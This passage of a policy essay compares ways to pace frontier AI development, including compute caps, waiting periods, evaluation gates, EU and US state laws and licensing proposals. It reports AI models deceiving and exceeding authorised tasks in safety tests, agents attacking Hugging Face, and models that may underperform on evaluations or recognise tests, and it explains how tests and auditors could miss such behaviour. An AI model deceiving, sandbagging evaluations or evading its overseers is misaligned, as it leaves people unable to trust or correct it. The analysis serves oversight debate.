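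A cap on the share of compute used for research also loosens as companies buy chips. If a company's total compute doubles, it can double its research compute and stay at 15%, so the authorities would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold research compute constant.

### Older models for AI research

To enforce the third option, the nine-month rule for models used in AI research, auditors would judge whether newer models' work counts as such research. They would have to do this for millions of small tasks, and the boundary is unclear because a model that repairs a general software library also helps the team that trains the next model. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but a company could use any of them to hide other research. The project would drop the exceptions if companies abused them.

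The rule does have two advantages over a compute cap. It delays the point at which a model is able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. If the sceptics are right that AI adds little to research, banning the newest assistant would also hardly slow a company down.

### A cap on assessed risk

The fourth option limits the danger directly instead of using these proxies. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period will lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company's average to stay below a threshold. The assessors would examine the company as well as its models, asking, for instance, whether it has a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and whether its managers would follow that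 plan.

The project illustrates the threshold with invented figures. Suppose that AI needs 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually every mental task, that this carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that regulation could cut the risk to 40%. With three frontier companies that each run the same monthly risk p,

1 − (1 − p)^(3 × 18) = 40%

which gives a p of about 0.9%, close to the 1% a month that the project suggests. The sum spreads the risk evenly over 18 months. If regulation stretched the process to 30 months, each company could run only about 0.6% a month. Both figures are enormous beside the limit that American aviation regulators set for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, as the project itself points out.

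Under a risk cap, unlike a compute cap, a company would gain by choosing a less efficient but safer algorithm, or by withdrawing a model that it had caught misbehaving. A cap set at a fixed share of compute also adds most of its extra time early, when capabilities are modest. The project thinks extra time is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

A company can evade a risk cap by persuading the assessor that its risk is low. Because risk has to be estimated, officials could also punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour, and nobody could prove the bias. A cap on compute shares applies equally to every company, and a breach can be measured, so an official who took a bribe to overlook one would be easier to catch.

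In August the project called this option its best guess at the ideal regime, though difficult to run. In November, on the same blog, Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) argued against adopting it yet. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver believes. He also thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would then make unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve models, and companies would carry on as before, with official approval. This is a strong objection to relying on the fourth option alone, and it is relevant to every scheme below that depends on someone declaring a model safe.

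### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a three-step plan in September. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as banks do with resident supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He argues that today's models are strong enough, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

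In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) turns part of this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The risk assessments would start when a company begins to train a model or use it internally, well before any release. Government could also block an internal training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, describes this power as close to a licence to train.

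The speed limit is a shorter version of the third option. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit's effect would depend on how the law defines "significantly", because a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait.

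Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with safety and security work exempt. It also postponed the first training phase of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident prompted it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the delay freed staff who helped find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Parekh adds that over 100 more technical employees are moving to safety work, and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

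Two groups have estimated what the waits would buy.

| Measure | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The first two columns of estimates are medians from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The two sources agree fairly well, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not an independent check. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait covers every incremental improvement from January 2027. He estimates that postponing the training run has an effect of only two or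 three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The delays are short because a company in the waiting period keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly behind. By these figures, a wait delays full automation of AI research by about as long as the wait itself, and superintelligence by two to two and a half times as long. If the second ratio held for longer waits, Amodei's extra year would require a wait of about six months. The ratio falls as the wait gets longer, at least between 14 and 60 days, so the required wait may be longer. This makes the nine months in the AI Futures Project's August proposal look less extreme.

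Amodei and the project also disagree about what the main limit should be. In September he floated both limiting compute for capabilities research and blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, he now prefers the threshold because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the compute limit, for the reasons Westover gives.

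### Gates that companies set for themselves

A threshold of this kind is an evaluation gate, which allows development or release to go on only after tests show that set conditions are met. Anthropic published the first company framework built on the idea in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed. These frameworks name dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards the company must have ready before it continues. The stage at which a gate applies matters as much as the capability level that triggers it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

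OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

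The case is good evidence that a company will give up a launch for safety reasons, even in a close race, but weaker evidence that gates limit how far the leaders advance. The decision concerned release, and a better model followed within about two months. The tests also caught bad behaviour rather than dangerous skills, so a more obedient model with the same or greater skills would have passed.

OpenAI went further on the day of Amodei's second essay. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the idea as requiring companies to have safeguards in place before each step up. Altman said in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply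 Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow. This is a limit on the level of capability, with a ceiling that can rise. But Parekh notes that OpenAI proposes no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

### What a test cannot rule out

Every limit triggered by evaluations relies on tests, which set a lower bound on what a model can do. Nobody yet has a reliable way to set an upper bound. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time.

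Part of the difficulty is that tests can miss rare successes. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average, and attempts are independent, it has a 61% chance of failing all of 100 test attempts, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.61. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. More testing narrows this gap, but only for the conditions that the testers tried. Somebody may later give the same model better software, train it further on a narrow subject, or run hundreds of copies that share what they learn. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned in this way in the Hugging Face attack, and in the company's later tests ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made such attacks far rarer. A score therefore describes a model with particular instructions and software, under particular conditions. The few days that testers get before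 a release limit how many conditions they can try.

A model may also score below its ability on an evaluation. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would train models to underperform in tests of AI research to avoid a tighter limit. A model might also underperform without being instructed to, if it recognised the test and had something to gain. Recognition, at least, is plausible, since some of Anthropic's newer models correctly identified the company's simulation as a simulation.

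The project thinks that auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. They could briefly train the model on the research tasks and see how quickly it improves, because a hidden skill should return much faster than a new one can develop. This requires tasks with answers that the auditors can check, which are scarce for the most advanced research. AI systems could also search the company's research records for signs that anyone had trained the model to fail. That could expose a dishonest company, but not a model that has learned to hold back without anyone intending it.

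How much an evaluation-triggered limit restrains developers depends on the burden of proof. If a company must stop only when a test reveals a dangerous ability, an inadequate test lets the model through. The same test would hold the model back if the company had to prove the ability absent or harmless before continuing, and by Westover's argument no company could honestly pass. Rules on compute shares and waiting periods avoid this choice because an auditor can check compliance without knowing how dangerous the model is.

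### A ban written into law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further than any of these proposals. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticized it that November in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Since no superintelligence exists, the bill could criminalize current AI only through the precursor list or the pause.

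The list of traits addresses a real problem, since a ban on superintelligence alone would apply only after somebody had built it. But each trait needs a definition, and officials have to test for it, with the same uncertainty about negative results.

Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need to define the term. Amodei points out that Anthropic has for years used models for mundane work such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks any company would be ill-advised to allow. His waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two without classifying every task.

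### Too weak, or too kind to the leaders

Critics who fear a loss of control find these measures far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculates that Anthropic's 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay. He assumes six more generations of models before the company can no longer stop them, and no progress during the waits. This is an upper estimate, more than twice the figure from Gould and Bostock's modelling. He objects most to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

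Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind the plan. Amodei holds that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that even the best practices on offer are woefully inadequate and don't justify that acceleration. Lifland would have companies pause AI research as soon as possible while the US government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers can learn to control much stronger models within a year or two. A modest delay is valuable if they can, but otherwise it only postpones the danger.

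The opposite complaint is that the leaders are writing rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but questions who should control it, observing that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier call from Anthropic to slow down was genuine.

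The charge fits some designs better than others. Amodei's rules would bind only companies at or near the frontier, so Anthropic would bear their burden from the start, while a small newcomer would be exempt until it caught up. A minimum share of chips for outside customers, however, can favor companies that already have many customers. Suppose two companies have 100,000 chips each, but one has enough customers to occupy 70,000 of them and the other only 7,000. If the 70% and 25% minimums apply only to chips in use, the established company can use 5,000 chips to improve its models and the newcomer only 500. Under Larsen and Dean's 15% cap, each could use 15,000.

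## What existing laws and licensing proposals restrict

Waiting periods, caps on research compute and bans on large training runs are still proposals. The rules that already bind frontier developers, or will from January 2027, are milder than their titles suggest. Neither New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act nor Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act stops a company from building or selling any particular model. Whether a rule limits the number of developers or how far the leaders advance depends on what it prohibits and whether any official can refuse permission.

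### What the European Union can stop

The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Regulators presume this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Third Way, an American think tank, notes that the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold based on their capabilities. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that a model has met the threshold, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their hardware against intruders.

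The European Commission can fine a company that breaches the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No other law covered here lets an authority take a frontier model off the market.

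The power applies case by case, and the Act sets no capability limit for all developers. A company that withdraws a model from the market still has it. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI had no plans to release the research models it was training when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the exemption arguably prevents the Commission from acting in a case like that.

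### One template in three states

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to match, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and place heavier duties on "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million.

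The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or other serious crime without supervision, or evade control. Harm from information that was already public does not count.

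Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on each new model listing the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In Illinois the framework has to address ten topics, including risk thresholds, review before release and the security of model weights.

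| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

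Developers do not need permission to train or release a model under these laws. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state checks that they do. Companies choose the limits in these frameworks themselves, but a voluntary promise to halt if evaluations find a certain capability becomes a legal duty once published. A company can still loosen the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

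The penalties are small compared with the rewards of breaking such a promise. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the highest state penalty, $3 million, equals about half an hour of revenue. The highest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

Earlier drafts were stricter. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers legally responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or very costly damage. The RAISE Act that New York legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That ban would have limited how advanced released models could be, but the final version dropped it. The final version also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work*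 (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Supporters see disclosure as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 aims to produce evidence about risk, so that legislators neither fix a bad policy too early nor act too late. On this view, the law should eventually help officials decide whether to impose a limit. The paper adds that California still has to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of ten kinds of AI law.

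### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the accord expects of companies training and deploying frontier models:

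1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The accord covers training, which the European law largely leaves alone, and calls for the outside audits that New York dropped. But it sets no FLOP threshold or penalty and creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that the companies' commitments might one day become law, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as keeping a tougher federal regime possible. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

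A board committee could hold back a dangerous model with or without the accord. Companies outside the six have promised nothing. These include Amazon, which released the leading American open-weight model, and every Chinese developer.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 also asks companies to give federal officials access to new models for 30 days before release, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. This voluntary review could delay a launch by a month, but the order gives no one a veto. That same month, the federal government banned access to Anthropic's Mythos for a few weeks. The ban is the strictest American restriction on a frontier model so far, and it did not come from the state laws or the voluntary review.

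Congress has not passed its own law. Restrepo (2026) says in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that this House bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Senator Maria Cantwell has offered another. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal statute would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. State rules vary less for frontier models than for other uses of AI, since the three states copied one another. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard required audits at least as rigorous.

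### Proposals that would let an authority refuse

A licensing rule reverses the usual default by requiring developers to get approval first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for considering one. It argued that ordinary product law might fail because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of released models, and capabilities spread quickly. It proposed that governments and experts write safety standards, that developers register and report what they build, and that an authority enforce the standards. The authority could fine violators or, more strictly, require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

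Licences are common in aviation, power generation and banking, but Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing AI developers could burden innovation and let established companies shape the rules. The standards they propose concern safety, so a regulator would have no quota of developers. The number of licensed developers would depend on how many applicants could pay for the tests and pass them, and how far the leaders advanced would depend on whether the regulator ever refused one of them a licence.

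Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a narrower scheme modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. He had backed transparency laws in the three states because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write precise rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of a model whose risks it found unacceptable.

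Amodei would confine the power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The scheme would limit how capable released models could be, but a company could still build a model that failed and use it internally. His November principles are meant to close this gap with a power to block internal training runs.

His proposal could also limit how many people hold powerful models, though he does not present it that way. Developers of advanced models would have to protect their weights to a strong security standard, and they cannot protect weights they have published. Applying that duty to every model above the threshold would in effect ban open-weight models of that size.

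### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would change what brings a developer under regulation. They think AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. A drug changes little after it is made, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's procedural failures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI company can likewise endanger others by guarding an algorithm badly, failing to notice a disloyal employee or combining two models that are harmless separately.

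One proposal would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A company might try to split itself into subsidiaries that each spend less, but courts and regulators already treat such groups as a single company in banking and labour law, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide.

Training compute is a worse trigger, in their view, partly because it is hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count compute spent on generating training data, on runs that failed and had to restart, or on a model that keeps learning after release. They would also have to decide whether to cover a small model if a large, covered one discovered its design. A compute threshold would also miss some capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly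 took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse still, because companies could avoid regulation by not looking for such behaviour.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI have since catalogued the ways in which ability grows without more training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a four-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini after it was given a better method for using extra computing time. It also cites research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. The paper proposes keeping rules for models and adding rules for companies, cloud providers and the systems that others build on a model.

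Regulating companies restricts them only through the duties it imposes, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. These could range from public disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. They also concede that their trigger for regulation would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to companies far behind the frontier. The only remedy they offer in that case is massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They write that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments.

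### Sorting the rules by effect

| Rule or proposal | Who is covered | What a developer may not do | Limit in effect | As training gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Skip the tests and reports, or keep selling a model that the Commission orders off the market | Level of released models, case by case | Capable models appear below the line unless the Commission designates them |
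| California, New York and Illinois | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Hide or misstate safety information, or break their own framework | Neither | Small companies reach the same abilities with few duties or none |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Nothing enforceable | Neither | Companies that have not signed catch up |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Developers of models that could endanger public safety | Deploy, and perhaps develop, without a licence | Either, depending on whom the regulator refuses | The regulator has more applicants to judge and more unlicensed developers to find |
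| Amodei, June 2026 | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Release a model that the government has blocked | Level of released models, and perhaps the number of holders | The threshold has to fall |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Companies spending over $1 billion a year on AI research | Depends on the duties chosen | Neither by itself | Coverage stays with the largest companies while others reach older capabilities |

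Governments have adopted five of these measures, counting the three states separately. None caps the number of developers or the size of a training run. Four require only disclosure, testing, reporting or audits, and the European law adds the power to withdraw a model. Most existing rules therefore do not directly limit how many developers reach the frontier or how far the leaders advance, though the EU is a partial exception. The licensing proposals would allow such limits, since their purpose is to let an authority refuse a license.

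Disclosure requirements can slow a leading developer by taking staff time away from training models, and an embarrassing test result may persuade a company to wait. But a company willing to publish bad results and accept the criticism can continue developing its models.

### Fixed thresholds and falling costs

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a threshold can be set so low that it burdens harmless models or so high that it misses dangerous ones. Falling costs produce both errors at once, because cheaper chips bring more developers over a FLOP threshold while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability without crossing it.

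A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours on chips that sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $56 million. If hardware keeps getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, the same run will cost about $15 million in five years, and many more companies will be able to train what the law calls a "frontier model", even if it is far from the frontier by then.

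Compute thresholds restrict less as algorithms improve. Grok 4's training run used about five times as much compute as the states' threshold. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a newcomer could match Grok 4 below the states' threshold about 18 months later, and below the European one after about three and a half years. If they cut it tenfold a year, that would take about eight months and 20 months, respectively.

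Some highly capable models may already fall below these compute thresholds. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 used too little training compute to count as a frontier model under the state laws, and Kimi K2.5, which scored almost the same, was below even the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The European Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but the states have no equivalent power over models below their threshold.

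Legislators have also tried thresholds in dollars. The RAISE Act originally covered only models whose training compute had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At $2 a chip-hour, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and it would buy 6.7 × 10²⁶ after five years of cheaper chips. A cost threshold exempts latecomers with small budgets, but it also exempts larger and larger training runs as chips get cheaper.

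### Compliance costs as an accidental limit

A law can reduce the number of developers without setting a limit, by making the work more expensive. Writing a framework, paying auditors and preparing incident reports cost about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these duties cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that sells $50 billion, 2% at $500 million, and 20% at $50 million. The smallest company might merge with another, stop training its own models or never start.

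Mandatory testing before release would probably burden newcomers more than paperwork would. A large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval, but a newcomer with one product has nothing to sell until it is approved. Testers are also scarce. The testing firm Irregular already works for several of the leading companies, and a newcomer might have to wait behind its competitors for an auditor the regulator accepts.

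Revenue thresholds reduce the regulatory burden on smaller developers. A company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a basic report in California, but needs no framework there and no audit in Illinois. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend a high spending threshold because it spares startups, reduces the pressure towards market concentration and lets regulators study the few companies that matter most. The European law eases the burden by excusing open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

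Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product would escape the states' heavier duties, but the spending test would cover it. Neither test would cover a small company that published the weights of a strong model and earned almost nothing from it, even though anyone could then download the model.

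## How each limit affects the other

Few existing rules cap the number of frontier developers or how far the leaders advance, so arguments about how the two limits interact rely more on forecasts and simple models than on experience. Followers catch up when only the leaders stop. If governments only keep newcomers out, the developers already at the frontier can still race one another, and those kept out gain by breaking the rules.

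### Holding back only the leaders

Suppose a rule stops three leading companies from advancing while five others trail them by six months. If the five keep their pace, all eight companies will have equally capable models half a year later. The frontier will not have moved, but nearly three times as many developers will have reached it, and any of them could have an accident, have its weights stolen or publish them.

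A freeze would also make the leaders less useful for defense. Mozilla and others had time to repair their software with Mythos Preview only because one company was well ahead. If eight companies advance together once the freeze ends, the next dangerous ability may appear at several of them within weeks, which would give defenders almost no warning.

Both effects are weaker if the followers owe their speed partly to the leaders they are chasing.

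### The American lead over China

The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about 4 to 8 months in raw capabilities, but that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It expects them to slow down because they train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halted leader would give them nothing new to copy. If the gap is steady today, Chinese developers are advancing as fast as American ones. If they then took a year to close it on their own, they would be advancing at between one third and two thirds of their present speed.

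Some evidence points to large-scale copying of American models. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic competes with all three, and a count of exchanges does not show how much their models gained. The newsletter essay *America First* finds it very plausible that pacing American companies would also slow open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. Scher and colleagues had expected a Chinese company to catch up about six months after an American halt. The less Chinese developers depend on American models, the closer the delay will be to six months rather than something longer.

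*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, published by Forethought) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, more compute speeds up progress by running more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. It also runs more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. By the follower-lag formula, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute and no one to copy trails by two years if training costs fall threefold a year, or by eleven months if they fall tenfold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. China's measured lag is shorter, as one would expect if copying makes up for part of its compute shortage.

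One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. Four equal American companies would then each have 2.25 times China's total, a lead of only nine months if costs fall at the slower rate and four months at the faster one. Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Shipping all the chips that Washington had licensed for China by May 2026 would have multiplied China's compute several times and removed much of the American margin.

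The United States might also lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project replies that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But someone would have to notice the threat in time, and a Chinese company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A large training run also takes months to prepare and finish, so a government that wants to be able to speed up again has to stop using up the lead well before it is gone.

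### Slowing down to protect the lead

Security gives the leaders a reason to slow down even if they care only about staying ahead. American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, as the AI Futures Project points out, so racing to superhuman AI could hand it to China almost at once. If an American company is six months ahead and spies copy its weights on the day it finishes, it loses its whole lead. If it had first spent four months on security that worked, it would have kept at least two months of that lead. Weak defences against distillation are another reason to slow down, since a leader that spends longer at lower capability levels gives its rivals weaker models to learn from.

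The argument fails if the company stops improving its models and its security gets no better, or if it can't reach the needed standard in time. It also assumes theft is a serious possibility.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a general slowdown favours whoever is behind, so they want the United States to advance as quickly as possible. They also think that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western models. If so, China would get some of the gains from faster American progress, unless American companies first stopped Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs.

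Amodei takes a position between the two. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it is leading in, since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. A rule that ties American restraint to "the lead" needs a way to measure it, and existing measures of the gap between open and closed models range from two months to ten.

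### Who gains from a freeze

A freeze could also rearrange the American industry. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a September report for the broadcaster NPR, Allyn (2026) describes critics who say that slowing the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. Li Yuhua (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes investors who also worry that safety thresholds will shut out latecomers. But Li also suggests that Elon Musk supports a slowdown partly because it would give his company xAI time to catch up. The same freeze can't both shut followers out and help them catch up, so the critics and Musk must have different rules in mind.

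The answer depends on whether developers below the line may keep advancing. Take a follower eight months behind and a freeze of twelve months, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old speed:

| Rule during the freeze | Follower keeps its full speed | Follower drops to half speed without new models to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the named leaders stop | 4 months ahead | 2 months behind |
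| Nobody may pass the level of the best model on the starting date | Level with the leader | 2 months behind |
| Everyone stops | 8 months behind | 8 months behind |

Only the last rule preserves the leaders' technical advantage in full. The critics' complaint therefore applies best to a universal halt, or to a cap that holds new training below the level of the models the leaders already sell. It applies poorly to Amodei's proposals, which would restrict only companies near the frontier.

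Leaders can still gain from rules that narrow their technical lead, because they can keep selling their existing models while a newcomer waits. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had just had its second profitable quarter in a row. Investors may also abandon a newcomer if they expect it will have to stop as soon as it reaches the frontier, where the profits are.

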